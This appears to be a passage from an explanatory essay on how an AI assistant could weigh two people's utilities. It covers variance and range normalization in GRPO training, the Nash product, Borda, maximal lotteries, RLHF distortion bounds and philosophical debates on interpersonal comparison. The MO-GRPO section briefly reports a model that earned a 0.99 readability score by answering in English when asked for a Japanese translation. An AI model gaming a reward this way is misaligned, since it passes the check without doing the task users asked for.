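Variance normalization has since been used to train language models. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has a model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the score combines several reward functions, the ones with the largest variance dominate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards up. It proves that, as the group grows, the correlation between each of K uncorrelated rewards and the total approaches 1/√K, which is a version of equal say.

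In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model got a readability score of 0.99 by answering in English. With variance normalization, the scores were 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for ordinary GRPO.

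*What to Edit Next* (2026) normalizes the variance of five rewards separately for each prompt, over a group of eight outputs. A reward has no effect if all eight outputs get the same score, but otherwise very small differences can count as much as large ones. The rewards measure different qualities of a text, and a reason to balance them is to get a better translation. If each reward stood for a person, the same procedure would determine how much each person counts. Someone with strong feelings about one prompt and weak ones about another would have the same spread of scores for both.

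### Rare catastrophes

A rare catastrophe can dominate a variance. Suppose we add to the five plans an outcome worth −100,000 to Bob and 6 to Ann, with a probability of one in a million in the reference distribution. This adds about 10,000 to Bob's variance, so his standard deviation rises from 4.47 to about 100 and c rises to about 31. Range normalization raises c even more, to about 10,000. But under variance normalization, the weights depend on the exact probability of an outcome that almost never happens. If the catastrophe were four times as likely, Bob's weight would be about half as large.

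An assistant that estimates the variance from a sample will usually miss the catastrophe, which appears in only about 1 percent of samples of 10,000 options. The assistant then usually estimates c at about 1.40, but if the catastrophe appears once, it estimates c at more than 300, and neither figure is close to 31. For some distributions of losses, the true variance is infinite, and the estimate never settles however large the sample.

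Small groups of outputs cause a different problem. A disaster that occurs in one output in a thousand appears in fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight. When it does appear, it increases the standard deviation by which the system divides its score. If seven outputs are equally good and the eighth is worse, the eighth's normalized score is −2.47 whether it contains a clumsy phrase or fatal medical advice.

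### From the average to the best

Armstrong prefers to divide each person's utilities by the gap between her best policy and the average policy. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he interprets this gap as what she would pay, in utility, to replace a random policy with one she controls. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* adds that the gap is what an agent that didn't know its own utility function would pay to learn it. Variance has no simple interpretation like this because it depends on squared utilities.

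For Ann and Bob, the gaps are 4.4 and 5, so c is 1.14 and B wins. This rule passes the umbrella test, since the irrelevant detail changes neither Ann's best policy nor her average. But it is sensitive to copies, and it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person gives nine of ten options a utility of 10 and the tenth a 0, while a second person gives one option a 10 and the rest a 0. The gaps are 1 and 9, so the person who is happy with almost anything gets nine times the weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the rule for this reason. Variance normalization gives both people the same weight.

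The rule also requires finding each person's best policy, which may be hard. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argues that a practical rule should be easy to estimate from samples, and that some form of variance is probably the easiest to estimate.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaces the average policy with one that picks a person at random and follows her favorite policy. Copies and options that are nobody's favorite then have no effect. But if nine friends want one thing and a tenth person wants another, with 1 at stake for each, the random choice gives the friends what they want 90 percent of the time. Each friend's gap is then 0.1 and the tenth person's is 0.9, so together the friends count 81 times as much as she does, instead of nine times. With only two people, their favorites always tie. Bob likes B and E equally. If he names B as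 his favorite, Ann's gap is 2 and his is 2.5, which makes c exactly 1.25. If he names E, Ann's gap grows to 5, c falls to 0.5 and B wins.

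## Can an assistant act well without knowing the scale?

Each normalization rule gives a single value of c, the multiplier on Ann's utilities. An assistant could instead assign a probability to each possible value of c and choose the plan with the highest expected sum. It could also use a rule that doesn't require c.

### Averaging over unknown scales

The answer from averaging over c depends on whose units we use, as it did earlier with multipliers of 3 and ⅓. Suppose one unit of Ann's utility is equally likely to be worth 4 or ¼ units of Bob's. The multiplier averages 2.125 in either person's units, but plan A scores higher in Bob's units (26.25 to 22.75) and plan B scores higher in Ann's (27.25 to 20.6).

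The two-envelopes problem has the same source. You are given one of two envelopes and told that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x dollars, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so swapping seems better. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat x as the same amount in both cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you gain $10 by swapping when you hold the smaller amount and lose $10 when you hold the larger, so on average you gain nothing.

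Bob's unit corresponds to x. An assistant that measures in Bob's units treats his unit as worth the same whether c is 4 or ¼. The table shows plan A's lead over plan B in each case.

| Unit | c = 4 | c = ¼ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Ann's | 2.75 | −16 | −6.6 |

Changing from Bob's unit to Ann's divides the first lead by 4 and multiplies the second by 4. A is still better in the first case and B in the second, but the second case now matters 16 times as much relative to the first as it did before.

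Measuring in dollars solves the envelope problem because a dollar is worth the same whichever envelope you hold. The assistant would need a unit like that. If it knew how strongly Bob feels and was unsure only about Ann, it should measure in Bob's units and choose A. If it was unsure only about Bob, it should choose B. Both sets of beliefs give the same odds on c, so those odds alone aren't enough to choose between A and B.

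A designer could try to treat the two people alike by making their multipliers add up to 1 in each case, but the result would depend on how we write the utilities. As written, Ann's and Bob's multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse, and B wins. If we had written Ann's utilities as running from 0 to 20, the same beliefs would make c equal to 2 or ⅛, and A would win narrowly. If the multipliers' product is set to 1 instead, B wins however we write the numbers. But nothing in the assistant's beliefs about the ratio supports that unit over Ann's or Bob's.

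The assistant could also compare each plan's share of the highest sum available for each value of c. The unit cancels in the division. When c is 4, the sums are 45 for A and 34 for B, so B achieves 76 percent of the best. When c is ¼, they are 7.5 and 11.5, so A achieves 65 percent. B has the higher average share, 88 percent against 83. But shares depend on the zero point. If we measure everyone's utilities from what they get under plan C, A has the higher average share, 80 percent against 74.

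### Do large groups help?

Uncertainty about scales does less harm in a large group. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) gives each person a utility function uᵢ and an unknown positive multiplier cᵢ that converts it to a common unit of welfare. The planner wants to maximize the average of cᵢuᵢ but observes only uᵢ plus a random error, so she maximizes the average of what she observes.

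Pivato assumes that people's multipliers are independent of one another, that each has an expected value of 1, and that none has a variance above σ². The errors have an expected value of 0 and variances of at most τ². With probability at least 1 − p, the planner's choice then comes within δ of the highest possible average welfare if the number of people N satisfies

N ≥ 8(M²σ² + τ²) / (pδ²)

where M² is an upper limit on the average squared utility of any option. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, σ² is 1 and τ² is 5. A group of 600,000 people then has a 99 percent chance of coming within 0.2 of the optimum, or about 1 percent of the total range.

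The multipliers matter less in a larger group because the planner's overestimates for some people cancel her underestimates for others. Suppose that 60 percent of a town share Ann's utilities and prefer A by 4, while 40 percent share Bob's and prefer B by 5. Each person's multiplier is 4 or ¼, independently and with equal probability. An assistant that ignores the multipliers chooses A, because A leads by an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 per person. This choice is wrong about 15 percent of the time in a town of 100 people and practically never in a town of 10,000.

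The choice of unit hardly matters in the larger town either. In each possible case, changing the unit multiplies the whole sum by a positive number, so the same plan stays best. The unit mattered for Ann and Bob because A was best in one case and B in the other, but in the larger town A is best in nearly every case.

The assumption that every multiplier has an expected value of 1 introduces the comparison between people. Pivato says that it involves no loss of generality, because if someone's multiplier has an expected value of 4, we can multiply her utilities by 4 and divide her multiplier by 4. This is mathematically correct, but the planner can do it only if she knows each person's expected multiplier in a common unit. Pivato assumes that a meaningful common unit exists and that the planner is unsure only of the exact multipliers. To use the theorem, an assistant would still need to know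 how strongly each person can be expected to feel, compared with the others.

The same theorem covers range normalization if uᵢ is a person's score between 0 and 1 and cᵢ is her true range in the common unit. If σ² is 1, a group of 320,000 people has a 99 percent chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible average, where 1 is the average person's true range. This is a reason to use range normalization that doesn't depend on equal influence, but it applies only to large groups in which people's ranges are unrelated to what they want.

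If the people who want B feel more strongly on average than the people who want A, the errors don't cancel. Suppose the multipliers of Bob's supporters average 1.5 times those of Ann's. In the average unit of Ann's supporters, the gains from B are 0.4 × 5 × 1.5 = 3 per person and the gains from A are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. B is now the better plan, but the assistant still chooses A, and a larger town makes the mistake more certain. The same happens at any ratio above 1.2. In his discussion of voting rules, Pivato explicitly excludes the possibility that people with some preference orders systematically have stronger preferences than people with others.

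Independence can fail as well. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how much migraines hurt. It will then underestimate the multiplier for everyone in town who gets migraines, or overestimate it for all of them, and adding more people with migraines doesn't average out the error.

Some evidence suggests that minorities can feel more strongly than majorities. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues asked voters in the 2006 student elections at Columbia University to rank the contests by importance and to choose where they would cast a single extra "bonus vote". They used the answers to construct distributions of how strongly people felt and to estimate how bonus votes would have changed the results. In their estimates, when minority preferences were particularly intense, the minority had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and when it won, total welfare had an 85 to 95 percent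 chance of rising. But these welfare figures depend on treating different voters' measured intensities as comparable, so they can't show whether one group's true scale is larger than another's.

### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

A small group can't rely on averages, so its assistant may do better with a rule that needs no relative scale. Arrow's original theorem covered rules that use only people's rankings. Sen showed in 1970 that, if utilities can't be compared between people, the theorem also holds for rules that use the extra information in utilities, such as the fact that B lies three fifths of the way from E to A for Ann.

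Suppose a rule ranks three or more options for any utility functions that a finite group of people might have, and meets four conditions:

- The ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- The ranking stays the same if we change each person's scale and offset separately.

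The rule must then be a dictatorship. There is one person such that whenever she prefers x to y, x ranks above y.

The proof shows that the last two conditions together prevent the rule from using anything except people's rankings. Suppose Ann's utilities for A and B are 10 and 6. If we divide them by 4 and subtract 1.5, we get 1 and 0. If we multiply them by 250 and subtract 1,500, we get 1,000 and 0. We can get any two numbers this way, as long as the first is larger. The fourth condition requires the rule to rank A and B the same way in all these cases. The third prevents it from using Ann's utilities for the other plans to measure how large her preference is. The rule can therefore use only the fact that she prefers A to B. This is true for every person and every pair of options, so the rule uses only rankings and Arrow's original theorem applies.

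Any rule that gives both Ann and Bob a say therefore has to break one of the conditions. The plain sum breaks the fourth condition. Range and variance normalization satisfy it but break the third, as the example with plan F showed.

### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies people's gains over a fallback option. John Nash proposed it in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem, where the fallback is what happens if the two sides fail to agree. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned it into a welfare function for a society, measuring each person's gain over an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone.

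If each person's worst plan counts as zero, the product of Ann's and Bob's utilities is 10 × 5 = 50 for plan A and 6 × 10 = 60 for plan B. Each of the other three plans is the worst for one of them and scores 0, so B wins. If the fallback is plan C, which is worth 6 to Ann and 0 to Bob, A gives gains over C of 4 and 5, with a product of 20. B gives gains of 0 and 10, with a product of 0, so A wins.

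Nash's solution also allows lotteries between plans. If each person's worst plan is set to zero, the best lottery chooses B with 75 percent probability and A with 25 percent. Ann's expected utility is then 7 and Bob's is 8.75, so the product is 61.25. If C is the fallback instead, no lottery does better than choosing A with certainty.

Moving just one person's zero can reverse the choice. If Bob's zero stays at his worst plan, A wins once Ann's zero is above 2. The product favors people with a good fallback. That makes sense in bargaining, because someone with a good fallback can walk away. It makes less sense for an assistant meant to help people impartially, since the person with the worse fallback may need more help.

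A fallback also gives everyone a veto, since multiplying gains makes sense only if nobody ends up worse off than under the fallback. Suppose music is already playing in the house that Ann and Bob share, and the assistant treats this as the fallback. Silence would leave Bob slightly worse off, so the assistant can't turn the music off, and Ann's migraine continues. If the house had been quiet and the assistant had treated silence as the fallback, Ann could have vetoed the music, so the result depends on whether music was already playing.

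The assistant could avoid this by setting zero at each person's worst option, but then the result again depends on which options are on the list. Adding plan F, which is worth −10 to Bob, makes A win by 150 to 120, as it did under range normalization.

Some problems have a natural zero. When people divide a set of goods, for example, each person's zero can be getting nothing. Aziz mentions that the fair-division website Spliddit allocates goods with a method based on the Nash product. A choice between two ways of spending a day has no such obvious zero.

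The product also favors even outcomes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the first answer has the higher product. To apply the product, an assistant has to know which utilities belong to the same person. According to the survey, one comparison per person isn't enough to learn this, because a group in which everyone is indifferent gives the same answers on average as a group split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

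### Borda and maximal lotteries

Rules that use only rankings need neither a scale nor a zero point. Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point from each person for every option that person likes less, and half a point for every other option they like equally. Ann gives A 4 points and B 2, while Bob gives A 2 points and B 3.5, so A wins 6 to 5.5.

The Borda rule treats the number of options ranked between two plans as the strength of a preference, so adding copies of a plan can change the result. Listing plan E twice makes A and B tie at 7 points, and listing it three times makes B win by 8.5 to 8.

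In a large population, the Borda rule can still come close to maximizing the sum. Pivato considers people whose rankings are given and whose utilities are random draws from the same distribution, sorted to match each person's ranking. Each person also has an independent multiplier, as before. With three options and a symmetric distribution, the Borda winner's average welfare comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible as the population grows. With more options, the best points to award depend on the distribution. For seven options and a normal distribution, with first place worth 1 and last place worth −1, second place should get 0.56, but the Borda rule gives it 0.67.

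Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, turns out to be a version of the Borda rule. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the fitted reward function r satisfies

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(z)])) = Borda score of x

where z is a randomly drawn comparison option and the Borda score is the probability that a random person picks x over z. The left side rises with r(x), so the options with the highest rewards are those with the highest Borda scores. This assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give each option any value. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features, the fitted function can even rank one answer below another when everyone prefers the first.

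For example, suppose Ann and Bob both have a noise parameter of 0.5 and answer questions about every pair of plans equally often. A wins 70.4 percent of its comparisons and B wins 68.5 percent, so the fitted reward is higher for A. But with equal noise parameters, B has the higher sum. When the two friends choose between A and B, they also pick B 52.2 percent of the time. A has the higher overall win rate because it beats the other plans more often than B does.

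Maximal lotteries use the direct comparisons instead. The margin of x over y is the share of people (or of answers) favoring x minus the share favoring y. A lottery gives each option a probability, and it is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. If one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the three friends' cycle, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, it picks each option with probability one third. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change how the lottery divides its probability among different options, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

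When Ann and Bob answer without error, A and B tie, and any lottery between those two plans is maximal. The rule excludes C, D and E but does not decide between A and B. With the noisy answers above, B beats every other plan, so the rule chooses B with certainty.

The table shows what each rule chooses when answers contain no errors, and how it avoids the impossibility theorem.

| Rule | Choice | How it escapes |
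|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | Uses relative scales |
| Range normalization | B | Uses people's best and worst options |
| Nash product, worst plan as zero | B, or a lottery favoring B | Uses people's worst options |
| Nash product, C as fallback | A | Uses people's utilities for C |
| Borda | A | Uses the ranks of other options |
| Maximal lotteries | Any lottery between A and B | Doesn't rank single options |

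### How much average utility can a method lose?

If a rule doesn't use relative scales, we can still measure how much worse it does than an assistant that knows everyone's utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, do this for methods that train language models on people's comparisons. They assume that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and the same noise parameter β. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, calculated for the worst possible group of people with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 2 can achieve as little as half the highest achievable average utility.

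Besides standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, they study Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward a maximal lottery. It takes its name from Nash's idea of equilibrium in games and has nothing to do with the Nash product. The bounds depend on the quantity

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. In practice, training usually keeps a model close to a reference model, its earlier version, so the table gives the bounds with and without such a limit.

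| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (Borda) | At most K², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning (maximal lotteries) | K | K |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least K | At least K |

If a person picks an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 in one percent of her answers, β is about 4.60 and K is about 2.34. Nash learning then always achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible average. Without the limit, the K² bound guarantees only 18 percent for the standard method. The same bound applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

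K arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. With β at 4.60, a tiny difference in utility raises the chance of picking the better option above one half by about 1.15 times the difference. A difference of 1 raises it by only 0.49. The answers therefore understate the strongest preferences, relative to very weak ones, by a factor of up to 1.15/0.49, or 2.34.

No method can avoid this loss if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 18.7 percent of people give a utility of 1 to one special option and 0 to the rest, while everyone else gives 0 to the special option and 0.1 to each of the others. Every pair of options then splits the answers evenly, so the data don't show which option is special. Its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. If there are many options, a method will almost certainly miss it and end up with less than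 half of the best possible average. As the majority's utilities shrink toward zero, and the minority shrinks to keep the answers even, the ratio of the special option's average utility to that of the others approaches K. If each person answers several questions, a more elaborate method might find the special option by examining each person's answers together, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the standard method and Nash learning still face the same lower bound.

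The upper bound for maximal lotteries holds because a maximal lottery at least ties, on average, with the option that has the highest average utility. The answers undercount a strong preference by at most a factor of K, so the lottery must have at least 1/K of that option's average utility. The argument also works when the model has to stay close to its reference model, since the lottery then at least ties with the best choice within that limit.

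The standard method can do much worse under the limit, because it may have learned its rewards from comparisons that no longer matter. Suppose there are three possible answers, x, y and z, and β is again 4.60. To 96 percent of people, z is worth 1, x is worth 0.22 and y is worth 0. To the other 4 percent, y is worth 1 and x and z are worth 0. People pick y over z 4.9 percent of the time and x over z 4.6 percent of the time, so if nearly all the comparisons involve z, the fitted reward is higher for y than for x.

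This does no harm as long as the model can answer z, which has the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never writes z, and training can't move the model far from the reference, the model has to choose between x and y. It favors y over x, even though y's average utility is 0.04 and x's is 0.21. People pick x about 70 percent of the time in direct comparisons, so Nash learning would have favored x. When the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the standard method's distortion can exceed any limit, whatever β is.

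These guarantees are possible only because people make errors. When everyone always picks the option she likes better, the worst-case loss grows with the number of options, even for methods that choose at random and even if utilities are normalized. The guarantees weaken as β rises because errors become rarer.

Even the measure of loss assumes a common scale. A maximal lottery depends only on people's answers, but its distortion compares averages of different people's utilities, and the shared noise parameter β puts those utilities in the same unit. Suppose that in the example with the special option, the 18.7 percent value it at 0.1 instead of 1, and their β is ten times as high. They give exactly the same answers, and all utilities still lie between 0 and 1, but the special option's average utility is now 0.019, so it has gone from the best option to the worst.

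The zero point matters too, because distortion is a ratio. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for every option, nobody's answers change. But in the original example, the special option's average utility becomes 1.187 and the others' becomes 1.081, so choosing another option loses less than 10 percent of the best possible average instead of more than half.

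## Is there a correct common unit to be found?

So far, every value of c, the multiplier on Ann's utilities, has come from an assumption, such as equal noise, equal generosity or equal ranges. Before we ask which assumption is true, we need to know whether there is anything for it to be true about. Economists and philosophers have given three answers:

- There is a fact about how Ann's utilities compare with Bob's, but their choices don't show it.
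- There is no such fact.
- The comparison is a value judgment or a convention, so people make it instead of discovering it.

The last two answers are compatible. Which answer is right affects what data an assistant should gather. If there is a hidden fact, the assistant can assign probabilities to values of c and look for new kinds of evidence. If there is no fact, a probability of one half that c is above 1.25 isn't a probability of anything, and no measurement can improve it. If people make the comparison themselves, the assistant should find out which rule they accept rather than how strongly they feel.

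### Missing evidence and missing facts

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence fits both it and a rival, and indeterminate if there is also no fact about which of the two is right. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the related point that we can lack the evidence to settle a comparison and still have no doubt that a fact exists. For example, nobody knows how many fish were in a given lake on a given day in 1700, but there was some number.

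In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. He thought we could never discover the difference if it were the same in all directions. His argument supports only underdetermination, since he allowed that such a difference may exist.

Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against treating comparisons of different people's utility as science. "Introspection does not enable A to measure what is going on in B's mind," he wrote in 1932. But he did not conclude that people should stop making such comparisons. According to an article in Mises Wire, his 1938 comment doesn't reject them as meaningless. In the comment's opening lines, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he calls the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

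Robbins's appeal to introspection may prove too much, because introspection doesn't show A that B has feelings at all, yet few people doubt that B has them. His argument is stronger if he claims only that comparing amounts of utility takes something beyond observation. Someone then has to supply it, and a designer who sets everyone's noise parameter to 1 has done so, perhaps without noticing.

### Harsanyi's argument from similarity

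Harsanyi thought we could infer what we can't observe. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. If everyone had the same utility function, he could simply ask how much he would enjoy it himself. People's utility functions differ, but the differences have causes, including genes, education and experience. So we can write

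uᵢ(x) = V(x, traitsᵢ)

where x is a person's situation and V stands for the psychological laws that turn situations and traits into utilities. These laws are the same for everyone. We know them poorly and will often misjudge people, especially those from other cultures, but Harsanyi insists that a mistaken comparison is not a meaningless one. He does admit a limit. If a group claims to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves him cold, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

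The difficulty is learning V. Suppose we replace V(x, traits) with k(traits) × V(x, traits), where k is positive and can vary with a person's traits. This rescales each person's utilities without changing their choices, so an assistant could learn exactly how every trait affects every choice without learning anything about k.

Harsanyi's reply relies on simplicity. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, he wrote in 1955, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". This is a good reason not to believe that one of two similar people feels a thousand times as much as the other. But Ann and Bob want different things, and simplicity doesn't clearly favor one value of c for them. One simple law is that everyone's utilities have the same range, which makes c equal to 1 and favors plan B. Another is that everyone's utilities have the same variance over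 the five plans, which makes c equal to 1.40 and favors plan A.

Gandjour discusses another defense of similarity, by Rossi (2011). Rossi argues that we can't interpret other people's behavior unless we believe they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Since we do interpret one another, we are already committed to the belief needed to compare people's utilities. Gandjour objects that an assistant must also compare people in different circumstances. For those cases, he thinks Rossi's account shows only how strong one of a person's preferences is relative to her others.

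### What a proxy would add

List states the missing assumption exactly. Suppose the assistant can observe some response that grows with the size of a person's gain, such as a facial expression, neural activity or how readily she chooses one option over another. Write it as

response = ψ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

where ψ is an increasing function. If ψ is the same for everyone, these responses and people's choices between lotteries together determine the relative scale. For example, suppose Ann smiles as much when she gets plan B instead of E as Bob does when he gets B instead of C. Her gain is 6 on her scale and his is 10 on his, so c is 10/6, or about 1.67, and plan A wins.

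If ψ can differ between people, the responses don't help us find a common unit, because Ann's responses would be the same if her utilities were ten times as large and her face a tenth as responsive.

List describes three attitudes to the assumption of a shared ψ. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because identical brain states involve identical feelings. A pragmatist, such as Harsanyi, adopts it as good scientific method. A skeptic answers that science gives us no reason to assume anything here.

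More data can count against the assumption that a response has the same ψ for both people. If Ann's and Bob's faces imply a c of 1 and their pulses imply a c of 2, then ψ differs between Ann and Bob for at least one of these responses. Agreement between faces and pulses would be weaker evidence for the assumption, because Ann may have a more reactive body, which would affect both.

List argues that underdetermined comparisons are still possible, and compares them to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no evidence could show which is right. People still translate, because they use convention and simplicity to choose one scheme. List thinks a shared ψ can play the same role for utility.

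The comparison with translation shows that someone can choose a scale for a reason rather than at random. But translating "Gavagai!" as "rabbit" harms nobody, since that translation and its rival both fit everything the speakers do. The choice of c decides whether Ann or Bob gets the better day, so the person who loses can fairly ask for a better reason than simplicity.

### Two states that count equally

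List's other proposal needs only choices between lotteries. Someone names two states and declares that moving from one to the other is an equal gain for everyone. Suppose the states are a day without food and a day with plenty of it. If Ann's and Bob's choices show that the gain is 20 on Ann's scale and 30 on Bob's, then c is 1.5 and plan A wins.

Harsanyi's proof shows why two states are enough. Suppose Ann in one situation is as well off as Bob in his, and the same is true of a second pair of situations. Then Ann's gain from moving from her first situation to her second equals Bob's gain from moving from his first to his second. Lotteries let us measure each person's other utility differences against that person's gain, so all their differences become comparable.

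List also allows the two states to differ from person to person. Range normalization is then a special case, in which the states are each person's own worst and best options. List presents the choice of states as normative. This helps a designer because people can argue about whether hunger is a fair standard more easily than they can argue about a noise parameter.

### Agreements about who minds more

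Harsanyi also proposed that a person could compare lives by imagining herself in them. Suppose Cara has an even chance of living Ann's day, with Ann's tastes, or Bob's day, with his. If she would choose plan A for that day, she treats c as above 1.25. Her choices between such lotteries would reveal the exact c she uses.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) objects to this kind of projection. In an example that Gandjour reports, a spectator born in 1980 can't take on the birth date of someone who lived in the first century BC. Adler's spectator instead ranks lives out of sympathy for the people who lead them. But with either method, another friend's c may differ from Cara's. Harsanyi expected people who knew the same psychological laws to agree. Without that assumption, we need another explanation for why people often agree.

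Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, show how people could come to agree on how to compare their utilities even if there is no fact about which comparison is correct. In their example, Adam and Eve each want to do the dishes if the other minds doing them more, but they disagree about who minds more. After each disagreement, they adjust their rates for converting one person's utility into the other's.

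Let d be the gap between their two rates and f(d) the gap after the next round of adjustment. Narens and Skyrms assume that f is continuous, that f(0) = 0, and that f(d) is smaller than d whenever d is above 0. The gap then shrinks toward zero. It keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it approaches some limit r. Because f is continuous, f(r) = r, and r must be 0 because f(d) is smaller than d for every d above 0.

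The theorem guarantees agreement but doesn't determine which value people agree on. Suppose Ann starts out thinking c is 2 and Bob thinks it is 0.5. If Ann closes an eighth of the gap between their values in each round and Bob closes a quarter, they settle on 1.5 and choose plan A. If Ann closes a quarter and Bob an eighth, they settle on 1 and choose plan B. The more stubborn person gets the better day, and both may come to believe they have discovered how much the other cares.

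Narens and R. Duncan Luce suggested in 2008 that people mistake such conventions for facts, and proposed a test with three people. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them to Adam's, and Adam and Susanne agree to multiply Adam's by 2 to convert them to Susanne's. Eve and Susanne should then use a factor of 4. If they have agreed on 3 instead, the three agreements can't all be facts. Consistent factors would be less conclusive, because people who discuss their factors together tend to remove such conflicts.

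Kenneth Binmore also bases comparisons on conventions, but in his account the conventions evolve across a whole society, and people can renegotiate the social contract as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects to Binmore's assumption that people care only about themselves. Selfish hunter-gatherers could have sustained cooperation only by reliably catching free riders. A sense of justice would then have given nobody an advantage, so it is hard to see why it evolved.

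*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) endorses the view that rational ethics would have little substance if utilities couldn't be compared. That is a reason to want a way of comparing them, but it isn't evidence that a correct one exists.

If comparisons are conventions, an assistant can learn them from behavior. The earlier proof that data can't reveal the scales assumed that each person acts only on her own rewards, and people who follow a shared convention don't. After watching Ann and Bob divide the chores for a year, the assistant could estimate the c they use. But it would also copy the results of past concessions. If Bob gave way because he couldn't afford to move out, the assistant would keep giving Ann more weight for that reason.

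### A unit from how gifts combine

Luce later argued that behavior does supply a natural unit for many people. In *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people* (Luce, 2009), he considers what happens when someone receives two things at once, and derives the formula

U(x and y) = U(x) + U(y) + δU(x)U(y)

where δ is −1, 0 or 1, depending on the person. If δ is −1, two gifts worth 0.5 each are worth 0.75 together, and no collection of gifts is ever worth as much as 1. If δ is 1, gifts are worth more together than apart, and no loss is ever as bad as −1. When δ is 0, utilities simply add up and there is no natural unit.

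For the other two types, the formula no longer holds if U is multiplied by ten. Luce concludes that these types have absolute scales and that Ann and Bob are equally well off when their values of U are equal.

But the formula breaks only because it requires δ to be 1 or −1. If δ can be any number, we can set it to −0.1 and value the same two gifts at 5 each and 7.5 together, without changing the person's behavior. Setting δ to −1 for both Ann and Bob makes the most Ann could gain equal to the most Bob could gain. This is much like range normalization and needs the same kind of justification. If Ann's δ is −1 and Bob's is 1, the rule makes the limit on her gains equal to the limit on his losses, which is harder to justify.

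### A common unit as a change in outcomes

Binmore quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that adding one man's happiness to another's is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. But a grocer can add apples to pears if she uses a unit that applies to both, such as weight or price. Caradonna and Raines ask when people's utilities have such a unit.

Their unit is a change that one can make to any outcome in larger or smaller amounts. Let φₜ(x) be the outcome x after adding an amount t of the change. Adding an amount of 0 leaves x as it was, and adding t and then s has the same effect as adding t + s at once. The change is a common unit if, for every person i,

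uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

whenever the change is possible.

Suppose, for example, that each person's utility is the number of dollars she has plus some value that she places on hours of music:

uᵢ = dollars + vᵢ(hours)

Economists call utilities quasilinear when adding t dollars raises everyone's utility by t, however much they like other things, such as music. The dollar is then a common unit. If an hour of music adds 40 to Ann's utility and 10 to Bob's, it is worth $40 to her and $10 to him.

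If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, each dollar adds 10 to her utility and only 1 to Bob's, so the dollar is no longer a common unit. The definition therefore fixes the relative scale, but only by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to both people, as payments also required.

Caradonna and Raines prove that every suitable unit determines a person's utilities up to a constant. So two people with identical preferences always have the same scale when their utilities share a unit. If Ann had a twin who ranked every outcome as she does but felt everything half as strongly, no common unit could represent the difference. The theory thus includes a version of Harsanyi's principle of similarity in its definition. Caradonna and Raines ask whether a planner can consistently treat a given set of utilities as amounts of the same thing, and they say they don't claim to measure what people feel.

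### A geometric test

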